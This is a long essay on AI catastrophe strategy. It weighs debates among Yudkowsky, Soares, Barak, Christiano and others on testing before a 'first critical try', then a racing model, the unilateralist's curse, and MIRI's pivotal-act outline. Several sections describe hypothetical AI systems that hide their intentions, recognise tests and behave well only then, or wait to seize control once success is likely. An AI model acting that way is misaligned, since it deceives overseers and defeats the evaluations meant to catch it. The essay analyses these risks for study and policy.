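Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into the time before any AI could kill everyone if it chose to, and the time after. Developers can run tests only in the first period, but they need the results to hold in the second. Suppose you tested whether your co-worker Bob should be dictator of your country by making him the pretend dictator of a town. He might behave well because the townspeople could still throw him out, so you would learn little about what he would do with an army.

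Barak objects that this is too "binary". Bob wouldn't go straight from the town to the country. AI systems will do the work of interns, then of junior staff, then of managers in charge of other AIs, and Barak expects misaligned systems to fail visibly along the way, on a growing scale. To avoid visible failures, they would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He doubts that, in a series of models each somewhat more capable than the last, a model would care only about taking over the world, identify with later models, and wait quietly for one of them to act. If developers did fail, he says, they would have had many chances to succeed and failed each time.

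Yudkowsky replied in the same discussion that the gap lies between failures that people can observe and learn from, and failures that kill the observers. Even if developers cross it gradually, he argued, what they learn from the first kind of failure must still hold once failures are fatal.

Both could be right about their main point, because a system's abilities can grow smoothly while its behaviour changes suddenly. Take a misaligned system that will act only when its chance of success is above 90%. As its developers improve it, that chance rises gradually from 1% to 80% and the system does nothing, but at 91% it acts. A less patient system would have tried at 10% and probably failed visibly, as Barak expects. They disagree largely about how patient misaligned systems will be, and whether developers will catch some clumsy deceivers before they build skilled ones.

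Another participant worried about a case where AIs can reliably hide their intentions above capability level X but can take over only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can then study deceptive AIs only below X, but their methods have to keep working all the way to Y. The deceptive AIs they catch may also be unrepresentative, because they are the ones that couldn't avoid detection.

Christiano gives two reasons to think the gap is narrower. Developers keep training their systems as the systems become more capable, so they don't have to align a weak system once and hope it stays aligned through one huge jump in capability. Training also rewards impressive work, which selects against a system that hides its abilities while it waits for an opportunity. The second reason is a stronger argument against hidden abilities than against hidden goals, because a system with almost any goal can do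 impressive work.

Deception is also one of the problems that arise as systems improve. Yudkowsky guesses that around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence might first arise after deception does, when the AI could already be hiding them. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception deliberately in weaker systems. He argues that the later problems matter only if researchers solve deception, since otherwise they have already lost, and that solving it would let them see the later problems and work on them. On this view, the example group should put much of its effort into finding out whether its system is deceiving it, which it will have to do largely through tests.

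### What 3,000 clean trials can show

Suppose the group runs its system 3,000 times in situations that give it a chance to cheat or escape, and it behaves well every time. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when f is about 0.001. The group can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. That still allows about 10 failures in 10,000 uses, and a popular product may be used 10,000 times in minutes. The group would need about 3 million trials without a failure to lower the limit to one in a million.

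Even this modest result holds only for conditions like those in the trials. If all the trials involved office work, the limit doesn't apply to a system that runs a power grid. No trial can safely include a real opportunity to take over the world, so the limit doesn't cover that situation either. The trials must also differ from one another, because 3,000 rewordings of the same test are closer to one trial than to 3,000.

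Passing tests is weaker evidence of safety if the system can tell a test from real use. Suppose the group thinks there is a 20% chance that its system is a deceiver, which behaves well whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves otherwise. An honest system passes every trial. A deceiver that recognises 99.9% of trials has a 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of passing all 3,000, so a clean record should reduce the group's suspicion from 20% to about 1%. A deceiver that recognises 99.99% passes about 74% of the time, so the suspicion should fall only to about 16%. If a deceiver would recognise every trial, a clean record is no evidence of honesty. Running many more trials of the same kind helps only if some of them fool the system.

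Current models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a study in which they trained models not to break rules covertly. In later tests the models broke rules covertly much less often, though they didn't stop completely. They also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and they behaved better when they believed they were. The researchers couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

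They learned this by reading the models' reasoning, and developers may not always be able to do that. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. If a model no longer mentions tests, it may have stopped noticing them or may notice them without writing that down, and its developer needs to know which. A clean test record is therefore less reassuring for Astra than it would be for a model whose reasoning people could follow, though being harder to monitor isn't evidence that Astra has harmful goals.

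### Testing until the warnings stop

In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a plan to test a system for signs of misalignment, retrain it if they found any, and repeat until it appeared well aligned. They would keep monitoring it after release and retrain it if new warning signs appeared. If it kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and try to explain why alignment didn't seem tractable. They hypothesize that, if powerful AI arrives soon, a fairly small number of rounds will probably be enough to produce a system that shows no warning signs.

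A system that shows no warning signs may still be misaligned, and how likely this is depends on how often training produces aligned systems. Suppose each round of training has a 10% chance of producing an aligned system, and the tests catch 95% of the misaligned ones. In 100 rounds, the group would produce about 10 aligned systems, all of which pass, and 90 misaligned ones, of which 4 or 5 pass. About 31% of the systems that pass would be misaligned. If training produced an aligned system half the time, the figure would be about 5%.

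These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats each round as a fresh attempt. Developers should do better than this if they find out why the last system failed, but they could do worse if they just train until the alarm stops, because that may teach the system to avoid setting it off. A company with a product to sell has a reason to accept that kind of fix, since customers can use the model again once a fault is a hundred times rarer. But the remaining cases are then harder to find when the company builds the next, stronger version.

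### The first critical try

The third premise concerns the first critical try, which doesn't have to be a planned launch. By Yudkowsky's standard, running a system counts as a critical try if the system could get onto the internet without permission and then either pay someone to assemble a dangerous technology or build something smarter than itself on hacked machines. A coding agent used inside a company could meet this standard, so the example group might make its first critical try without knowing it, perhaps months before its planned launch.

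Christiano agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. He thinks there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like a sudden coup, with little opportunity to resist. But he thinks researchers can still learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures, and says Yudkowsky often treats the need to succeed on the first critical try as if it ruled this out. Researchers can already study small models of alignment failures, and can work toward standards for understanding a system's inner workings that they can't yet meet.

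He worries that developers can build valuable products without solving alignment, so they aren't forced to solve it before it is too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has a much smaller effect on the scientific one. If he is right, good intentions matter a great deal, because a group that looks for failures it could profitably ignore will learn things that a careless company won't.

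It is also uncertain whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists this among three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, along with how hard alignment is and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. Barak expects AI to strengthen both humanity's defences and the threats to it. But he accepts that once society relies on many AI systems for its infrastructure, they could cause damage up to an extinction-level event if they all turned malicious at once. He hopes that researchers will have good ways to measure and monitor them by then.

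A smaller disaster might make people act before that point. *Preparing for a warning shot* defines a warning shot as a public display of misalignment that isn't an existential catastrophe. It argues that AI abilities are uneven and that progress may be slower than early writers on AI safety expected, which weakens their common assumption that no warning shot would come in time. An AI could attempt something terrible without being capable enough to finish it.

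Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Will there be warning shots?* that a superintelligence wouldn't make a clumsy mistake that left people time to switch it off. They think a clear AI disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker system, whose developer could then fix that system's particular fault and consider the problem solved. They also warn of what they call the "Lemoine effect", after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. When someone raises an alarm too early, other people reasonably dismiss it, then keep dismissing it after the evidence has improved.

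People can also disagree about whether a warning has happened. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users. The writer Gwern Branwen, quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, wrote that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", and that someone else may see only a minor, easily patched bug. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers pandemics caused by AI, military uses and attacks on critical infrastructure. It concludes that quite plausibly no warning shot will bring an adequate response, partly because the event has to come early enough for people to react.

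The example group is better placed than most to learn from a warning, since it already believes its system may be dangerous. But it could still get used to small failures, as NASA did with the rubber seals. It also can't assume that its rivals will draw the same conclusion from a warning.

### Succeeding without trial and error

Engineers can build a space probe that works the first time because they understand its parts and the conditions it will meet. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are nowhere near that level of understanding. In their view, even the operators at Chernobyl were better off, because their reactor was theoretically well understood and they had safety manuals, though they neglected them. No such manual exists for AI, because nobody understands how these systems work internally well enough to write one.

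The comparison is too hard on the operators. In 1992 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group revised its account of the Chernobyl accident and put more of the blame on the reactor's design. The control rods, which were supposed to shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power as they went in. But the revised account fits the pessimists' argument at least as well, since operators who were trying to make the reactor safe set off a fault they didn't know about.

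MIRI gives the example of an AI designing microscopic machines for use in one room. Its developers would need to know whether it is thinking only about that room, whether it represents the goal they gave it, and how far ahead it is planning. They would like to check by looking inside it, but nobody knows how to do this. MIRI also points to ordinary software, where versions that resist attack and failure almost always lag far behind versions that merely work.

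Barak uses ordinary software to make the opposite point. Nobody fully understands the tens of millions of lines of code in Microsoft Windows, but people can still use it and shape it. This shows that useful control doesn't require complete understanding. However, Microsoft often learns about a serious flaw after someone has exploited it, and then releases a fix. Developers can't rely on that kind of trial and error for the first critical try.

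In *Isn’t it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they see no reason in principle why humanity couldn't build an aligned superintelligence with much better understanding and different tools, but they consider current methods a dead end for building one. Christiano thinks they know less about the difficulty than they claim. Society has spent very little effort on alignment, and he doubts that MIRI could solve most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. MIRI's researchers once tried and failed to find a formula for an AI that would let people switch it off, and he regards this as only weak evidence that no such AI is possible. The example group would have to act without knowing whether it needed three more months of research or thirty more years.

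### Could a safer system be useful enough?

The group might not have to make a superintelligence safe on its own if a less dangerous AI could help first. In a written debate with Yudkowsky in September 2021, Richard Ngo, also an AI researcher, suggested that an AI could understand the world much better than humans do while being much worse at pursuing goals in it. Evolution shaped human brains to survive and compete, and hardly at all to do science. An AI trained mostly on scientific problems might therefore become a brilliant scientist without acquiring a drive to control anything. Ngo imagined one that could run experiments for a few hours or days but would lose track of what it was doing after a week. Such a system might help with alignment research before anyone built one that could take over.

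Yudkowsky answered that you can't build an AI that is very good at driving red cars but can't drive blue ones. Both tasks use the same skill, even if the AI has only ever driven red cars. He thinks scientific research and taking over the world also share a skill, that of searching through possible actions for the ones that lead to a chosen result. He also didn't trust a short memory to keep an AI safe. He recalled a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens, or fragments of text, and could then handle about 4,000.

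He did concede that an AI might become superhuman at proving theorems by combining a huge number of shallow patterns, without becoming dangerous in the way he feared. If a computer-checkable proof would somehow save the world, he would immediately make that the main direction of research, but he knew of no such proof. The tasks that might end the danger seemed to require an AI to form hypotheses about the real world, plan experiments or understand people, and he expected each of these to bring it closer to the abilities it would need for a takeover.

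Ngo also distinguished an AI that describes the best plan for a hypothetical situation from one that chooses its words to get what it wants. Yudkowsky thought the first might be slightly safer, but that the two could differ by only a single line of code, because someone could enter the real situation as the hypothetical one. Soares, who moderated the debate, added that the danger can come from the plan itself. For example, a plan that makes a company succeed almost every time, whatever its competitors do, must contain ways of overcoming obstacles, and it would be powerful whether or not the AI that wrote it had goals of its own.

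AI systems have since become much better at mathematics without trying to take over the world. Ngo would have predicted this, but Yudkowsky had allowed for it too. They have also become better at working alone for long periods, because customers want AI that finishes jobs and developers train for it. This makes Ngo's forgetful scientist less likely to appear by accident. A well-intentioned group could still build one on purpose and give up the income from a more independent system. The group might not be able to rely on it for long, since Yudkowsky expected less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and AGI that would destroy the world if someone gave it more computing power.

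### Does it matter who builds it?

In the calculation at the start, going ahead lowers the total risk when p < r × q, where r is the chance that a rival builds AGI anyway. If the builder doesn't matter, the group's system is as likely to cause a catastrophe as a careless rival's, so p = q. Going ahead then can't lower the total risk, because r would have to be above 1. A small difference between p and q hardly changes this. If p is 0.95 and q is 0.99, going ahead lowers the total risk only if r is above about 96%.

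The four premises don't establish that p and q are this close. Even if training is unreliable, good behaviour need not carry over, and developers lack understanding, a system could still have only a 30% chance of failing. Suppose a catastrophe requires that training goes wrong, that the tests miss it, and that nobody can correct the failure afterwards. If a careless company has a 90% chance of each, given that the earlier ones have happened, its total risk is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If the example group's care reduces the first figure to 70% and the second to 50%, its risk is about 32%. That is still a terrible risk to take with everyone's lives, but it is less than half the company's, and on these numbers going ahead lowers the total risk whenever r is above about 43%. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that no amount of care could reduce the first two figures that far with current methods.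 They may be right, but the claim depends on how AI systems will behave at a level of ability nobody has yet been able to study.

Even if they are right, motives could affect what happens before anyone builds the system. A group that wants a good outcome and accepts all four premises has good reason not to scale up its recipe, while a group that cares only about winning does not. So it can matter who finds the recipe, even if the result would be the same whoever used it. If the well-intentioned group does go ahead, it will need time for the better training and testing that lower its risk, and it has that time only while its rivals stay behind.

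## Rivals and how long a lead lasts

Suppose the example group plans to spend eight months of its one-year lead testing small versions of its system. In the second month it hears that its nearest rival has bought enough hardware for a full-scale run, so it shortens the tests to four months. The rival hears about this and drops one of its safety reviews. The group, now less sure of winning, cuts another month of testing. Both systems are now more dangerous than their makers planned, even though nobody in either organisation has become less worried about a catastrophe.

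### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this spiral with a simple mathematical model. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

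A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The scale runs from e = 0, where the team doesn't care who succeeds, to e = 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The last variable, µ, measures how much skill matters. When µ is large, the gaps between teams are usually too wide for anyone to close by skipping precautions.

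Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both start at complete safety. If one lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, so the team gains about 0.01. It also loses 0.005, because the half of cases it would have won anyway now carry an extra 1% chance of disaster. Lowering safety is therefore a net gain, and the same is true for the other team. As safety falls, a win is worth less because it more often ends in disaster. At s = 0.5, another cut of 0.01 would gain 0.005 and lose 0.005, so both teams stop there. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

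The winner now has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. If both teams had been completely safe, each would still have won half the time, with no disasters. The race has halved the value of the outcome to each team without making either more likely to win.

In general, teams that know nobody's capability choose s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. The model also covers teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. With e = 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

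| Teams | µ | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. A team's precautions matter only if it wins, and one of five equal teams wins only a fifth of the time, so it loses less by cutting precautions. But more teams can make the race safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

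Lower enmity always helps. For two teams with µ = 1 that know nothing about capability, lowering enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 50% to zero.

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when the teams know how far apart they are. Suppose both teams know that one leads by 0.3, and e = 1. To overtake, the second team must choose a safety level more than 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader stays at 0.5, the second team can win with a safety level just under 0.2, and it prefers an almost 20% chance of success to losing. The leader must therefore drop to 0.3, where the second team could win only by giving up safety completely. The leader then wins every time, but has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. In this version of the model, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, so with the same lead and e = 0.5, it could stay at 0.6.

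Armstrong and colleagues found that, in their model, AI development is always safest when nobody knows anything about anyone's capability, including their own. They thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this, because the researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. Companies can now compare their AI systems on public rankings every few weeks. If the model is right, this makes them less careful, but the model leaves out governments and customers, who can use the same rankings to notice danger.

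### What the model assumes

The model assumes that a team which takes every precaution will not cause a disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject this. If the most careful team possible still had only a 10% chance of success, a race could take away at most that 10%, so racing would make little difference. The model is most useful to people who think alignment is possible but takes time.

It also assumes that safety work always slows developers down. A six-month delay for testing does, but some safety work makes a product more reliable and helps it sell. And it assumes that the first AI determines the whole outcome, so a team that finishes second has no influence. If several companies will have similar systems for years, coming first matters less.

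Finally, every team in the model understands the danger and wants to avoid it, which is partly why the model is relevant to well-intentioned developers. Such developers can still have high enmity. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, warns that authoritarian states could use superintelligence to conquer the world and take total control at home. Someone who believes this may sincerely think a rival's success would be almost as bad as a disaster. In the model, that belief makes them cut safety as much as greed or hatred would.

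### Careful groups that decide separately

Even without a race, the risk is higher when several groups could build a dangerous AGI. Suppose five well-intentioned groups each find a way to build AGI, and building it would be a mistake. If each group has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead after studying the question, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

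Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It affects any group in which each person could take some action alone and wants to do so only if it benefits everyone. Each person estimates the benefit with some error. Whether the action happens then depends on the most optimistic person, whose estimate tends to be too high even if the average estimate is right. In one example, the action's harm equals the typical size of an estimating error. A single person goes ahead about 16% of the time, but with four people the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

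Nobody in this argument is selfish or in a hurry, so better motives wouldn't help, but allowing for the unilateralist's curse could. Bostrom and colleagues suggest asking what you would believe if you learned that everyone else in your position had decided against acting. In one version of their model, a person deciding alone should act whenever the expected benefit is positive. With four people, each should act only if the benefit looks at least as large as the typical error in estimating it. The example group could apply this rule without contacting anyone, but it would need some idea of how many other groups there are.

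The groups could also hand the decision to someone else. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) propose that people defer to the group in how they act but keep their own beliefs. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards acting, though they would prefer deference to laws and other institutions. This is awkward for a group with a secret recipe, because asking others to decide would reveal that there is something to decide.

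The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar choice in 1939, when he realised that a chain reaction from splitting uranium could make an extremely powerful bomb possible. He first resolved to tell nobody, but when war broke out he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues. This set off the British atomic bomb project, according to Bostrom and colleagues. Rotblat had acted with good motives, but he later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, and he left the Manhattan Project.

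The 41% figure depends on the assumption that developers' errors are independent. AI developers read the same research and hire from the same universities, so they may make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, there would be only a 10% chance that any of them went ahead, but if one did, they all would. The model also assumes that the result of an action doesn't depend on who takes it. A careful AGI project may be safer than a careless one, although the group that goes ahead will tend to be the one that sees the least danger.

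*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice to conform. People who acted without permission have sometimes been right. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* adds that the curse doesn't affect every group of decision-makers. Both points are fair, but a good general record for unilateral action is little reassurance when one mistake could be final. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 one landowner who wanted to hunt them started a plague that nobody could undo.

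### How far ahead are the leaders?

Leads in 2026 look much shorter than the year or more that Yudkowsky asked for in 2017. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines benchmark results into a capability index. In its 2026 figures, the median time at the top is about seven weeks, and open models, which anyone can download and run, are about four months behind the best.

The lag for open models matters because a developer can't withdraw a model once people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards. If a careful company built the first system able to cause a catastrophe, and the lag stayed the same, people with none of its caution could be running something similar about four months later. But the lag depends on developers continuing to release their best models openly, and they might stop if the models became dangerous enough.

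These figures don't measure how long a rival would need to copy an AGI. Epoch AI can compare only systems that outsiders can test, and a company may have a much stronger model that it hasn't released. If every company held its models back for the same time, the measured gaps would be about right. If only the leader held its models back, its lead would be longer than it appears, and its rivals might not know.

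Time at the top also depends on when companies release models. Suppose company A's research is always six weeks ahead of company B's, and each releases a model every three months, with B's coming out midway between A's. B could take first place with every release, although it is never ahead in research. Time at the top can also overstate a lead, since a company might stay there for months only because its rival postponed a launch.

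A public model is also easier to match than a secret one. Rivals can study how it behaves and train their own systems on its answers, and they know that what it does is possible. A small team that made the kind of sudden breakthrough Byrnes expects might also reach superintelligence without ever appearing on the index.

How much a developer can do with a week of lead also varies. If AI made alignment research ten times faster, the developer could do as much of it in seven weeks as it can now in 70, provided that it could trust the AI doing the work. But AI could speed up the rival's work as well, and the developer would still have only seven weeks to hold meetings or persuade a government.

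### National leads and company leads

American companies may have a longer lead over Chinese ones than over each other. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power for AI as China, and that this gave it a lead of one to two years. But no single company controls all of America's computers. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5 to 10%, and the Chinese company DeepSeek barely 1%. In its scenario, China gathers most of its computers into one national project and ends up only three to six months behind, despite having a fifth as much computing power as America.

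How long a careful company can pause depends on its lead over its nearest rival, which may be in the same city. A national lead of a year doesn't let one American company pause for a year if another is seven weeks behind it. A way to make all the American companies slow down together would help.

Some safety work delays a company too little to affect the race much. Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten that testing a model for dangerous abilities might cost a company $25 million, when training the model costs $25 billion or more. People at AI companies told him that the full cost would be nearer 1% of the training cost, because of delays and added complexity. He thinks likely future rules might add another 1%. If having ten times the computing power puts a company one to two years ahead, losing 2% of its computing power would set it back about three to six days.

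The same conversion gives a much longer delay for a company that takes safety as seriously as Yudkowsky wants. Giving up half its computing power would delay it by about four to seven months, and stopping for a year would delay it by a year. So a company with a seven-week lead can run today's safety tests and easily stay ahead, but it would lose its lead if it stopped to work out why its system behaves as it does, unless its rivals stopped too.

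Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* also disputes Alexander's claim that China's leaders don't really believe in superintelligence and so are content to stay a year or two behind. It argues that they could change their minds, and that probably no one could keep a real breakthrough secret for years.

### How a lead can disappear

A group can lose its lead even if its rivals' research doesn't improve. It would lose the most if a rival stole the weights of a finished model, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The thief would need computers to run the model but could skip the research and training, so a one-year lead could shrink to the time it takes to install the files. Stealing ideas does less damage because the thief still has to build the system. According to Astral Codex Ten, most advances in the United States or China soon spread to the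 other country or are stolen by it. The blog also says that a Californian law, SB 53, makes large developers report how they secure unreleased weights. These reports help outsiders notice weak security, but they don't stop a determined government from stealing the weights.

A group's own members can leak its ideas without any theft. Suppose each of the example group's 300 members independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing the main idea during the year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. If each has a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of a leak is about 95%. The leaker might be boasting to a friend, or might sincerely believe that the world ought to know. In the second case, the unilateralist's curse applies inside the group as well.

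Outsiders can also work out a secret for themselves. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked. Staff at The Progressive, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it, because they thought secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons.

In the racing model, a leader that knows its lead has gone has no time left for safety. But if a rival secretly copied the example group's recipe in March, the group might not realize it had lost its lead, and might spend the rest of the year on careful tests while the rival finished its system in the summer. Good security therefore lets a careful group act on its own estimate of its lead.

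### Should careful developers race?

The usual argument for racing is that someone will build AGI soon whatever careful people do, so it should be someone careful. Situational Awareness adds that every month of lead matters for safety, and that the danger is greatest in a tight race. On this view, moving fast now would let the leader slow down later, when its systems are more dangerous.

The rules of the racing model provide a way to test this argument. Suppose two teams compete with µ = 1. One is careless and always chooses a safety level of 0.2. The other is completely unselfish, with no enmity towards its rival, and wants only a good outcome, whoever wins. If the careful team stays out, the chance of a good outcome is 20%. If it enters with complete safety, it wins only 2% of the time, and the chance of a good outcome rises to about 22%. Its best choice is to give up nearly half its safety,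 lowering it to about 0.53. It then wins 22% of the time, and the chance of a good outcome is about 27%.

That result depends on the careless team ignoring its new competitor. If the competition makes the careless team cut its safety from 0.2 to 0.1, the chance of a good outcome falls to about 17%, which is worse than if the careful team had stayed out. If the careful team instead keeps complete safety and persuades the careless team to raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.3, the chance rises to 33%. The numbers are invented, but a small change in how rivals behave can matter more than who wins.

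In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, published in December 2025, Wei Dai argues that MIRI's old plan drew others into the race and made it very hard for people calling for a pause to attract attention and resources. Anyone who says that humanity must not build AGI yet, while hurrying to build it, gives others a reason to discount the warning. Byrnes doubts that MIRI's plan had much effect on DeepMind, whose founders probably expected MIRI to fail and chose a very different line of research. A company with billions of dollars and a leading model is more likely than a small nonprofit to frighten others into racing.

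Dai compares a small team checking its own work with cryptography. Researchers there have published proofs that a system was secure, had the whole field examine them, and found years later that an assumption was wrong. The small team has a harder problem and fewer people looking for mistakes. One participant in the same discussion replied that nobody should build AGI, but if someone is going to anyway, it might be right to build it first, provided you really know how to align it. Under that condition, the example group could hurry only after it had solved alignment, rather than in the hope of solving it on the way.

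Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, defends competing on different grounds. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he denies that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where all the companies would rather go slowly together than race together, but each goes fast because it can't rely on the others. Karnofsky thinks too many of the people building AI want to race. Some don't believe in the danger, and others may accept it for the chance to build the most successful business in history. If Anthropic withdrew, he says, its rivals would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. He expects progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his worries left the industry.

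Karnofsky's reasons for staying don't require Anthropic to win. A company at the frontier can develop cheap safety measures that others copy, try out policies that governments might later require, and show the world what the latest systems can do. In the two-team example, this is the case where the careless team's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.3, which produces the best result. But the benefit has to outweigh the pressure that another strong competitor puts on everyone else. He grants that progress would be a little slower without people like him, and says he would like it to be slower, other things being equal.

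Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, who co-founded it, and 80,000 Hours notes that this makes it impossible for people to see him as independent. His argument may still be right, but any developer can use it, including one that is less careful than it thinks. One test is whether rivals would slow down if they were certain everyone else would. If so, they are in something like a prisoner's dilemma after all, and a way to verify each other's behaviour could let them all slow down. If not, one careful company can't end the race by setting an example, and someone would have to change the others' minds or compel them.

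Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts in 2022, is more hopeful about changing minds. She argues that if an unaligned superintelligence would probably kill its builders too, nobody has a real interest in building one, and people only need to understand this. She also disputes the idea that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. For example, countries barely pursue human cloning, even without an explicit agreement, and American regulators banned human trials of a vaccine against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Financial incentives can also be weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

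Grace's examples show that delay is possible, and the vaccine case also shows that it can lead to deaths. But a regulator could stop the vaccine trials without convincing everyone who wanted to run them, whereas no single regulator covers all the AI companies, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Karnofsky partly agrees with Grace, because he also thinks the risk can't become really low without government policy, but he thinks careful developers should keep competing in the meantime. Grace thinks people gave up on slowing AI before they had seriously tried.

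In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander questions whether it matters much who comes first. The pioneers of electricity, cars and computers became rich, but every developed country soon had the technology and nobody ended up ruling the world. Nuclear weapons were different, because a country without them had nothing nearly as powerful. AI would be like that only if one system suddenly improved itself far beyond all the others, perhaps overnight. Then nobody would have time to find and fix its faults at each stage, so alignment would be at its hardest and the winner would probably die. If AI improves more gradually, rivals can catch up and coming first is worth much less.

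*Against Racing to AGI* argues that racing isn't even in powerful countries' own interest, because it raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and reduces the chance that safety research will succeed.

Alexander's argument is strong against people who want to race for national greatness while dismissing the danger of AI. It is weaker against Karnofsky, who cares about which company sets the standard of safety. It also leaves out some cases in between, such as one where AI speeds up research a lot but still leaves people time to test each new version. A lead of a few months could be decisive in that case. Even then, the first group to build a safe AGI would end the danger only if it could use the AGI to stop its rivals or make their systems safer.

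## Ending the danger with one decisive act

Suppose the example group finishes its AGI in the tenth month of its one-year lead, and the system does what its makers want. The group then has about two months before its nearest rival catches up. Using the AGI to cure diseases or make money would not delay the rival's system. In December 2017 MIRI published an outline of how a careful developer might use such an AGI to end the vulnerable period.

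### Working back from a good future

MIRI worked backwards from the outcome it wanted, asking at each step what would most likely bring it about, until it reached something people could already work on. It wanted humanity to reach the best possible long-run future, but thought nobody could yet say with much confidence what that would be. It expected that anyone who rushed to make one vision permanent would probably get it catastrophically wrong. So it thought humanity would need a stable period to improve its judgement and learn to align even fully independent AI systems before making permanent decisions.

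People can't deliberate like that if any of several companies might destroy the world next year, so the vulnerable period would have to end first. Ending it would take a technology powerful enough to remove the danger everywhere. MIRI could think of several, but it expected AGI to arrive before any of them, so developers would probably have to use AGI to invent one. MIRI had in mind a task-based AGI, which would do a fairly small set of science and engineering jobs given to it by its operators and wouldn't have to govern anything.

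MIRI expected alignment to be hard, and harder with every ability that developers added, so it wanted them to build a minimal aligned AGI. If the job is to design a machine, for example, the system doesn't need to be good at predicting its operators' reactions, and leaving that skill out makes it less able to deceive them.

Some readers took this to mean an AGI with minimal alignment. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, corrected them in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*. He wrote that developers should do as much safety work as they can and also keep the system's abilities to the minimum. They shouldn't rely on its weakness to keep it safe, because it might turn out much smarter than they intended, and it should fail safely even then. A participant in the later discussion wanted a system that never looks for solutions its developers don't want, because one that looks for them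 and fails, perhaps for lack of computing power, might succeed on a larger computer.

The project would need a long enough lead for all this work, and would have to meet requirements much like the six that Yudkowsky set out. Its developers would also have to know which problem each part of the system was working on and how the parts interacted, and avoid any change that made them lose this understanding. MIRI didn't think they could add it at the end, because most kinds of AGI would take years to align once built. Leading researchers would therefore have to move early towards kinds of AI that people can understand, and MIRI aimed its research at helping them do so. The field instead developed large trained networks whose workings developers still mostly can't understand.

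Bensinger also stressed that this was what MIRI would be least surprised to see in a world where things had gone well, not MIRI's plan for itself. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, gave a similar list of things that have to go right. There must be some strategy that an early, alignable AGI could carry out to prevent catastrophe, and a leading organisation must know and accept it. Governments mustn't get in the way. The organisation's managers must be able to tell real solutions to alignment from fake ones under great pressure.

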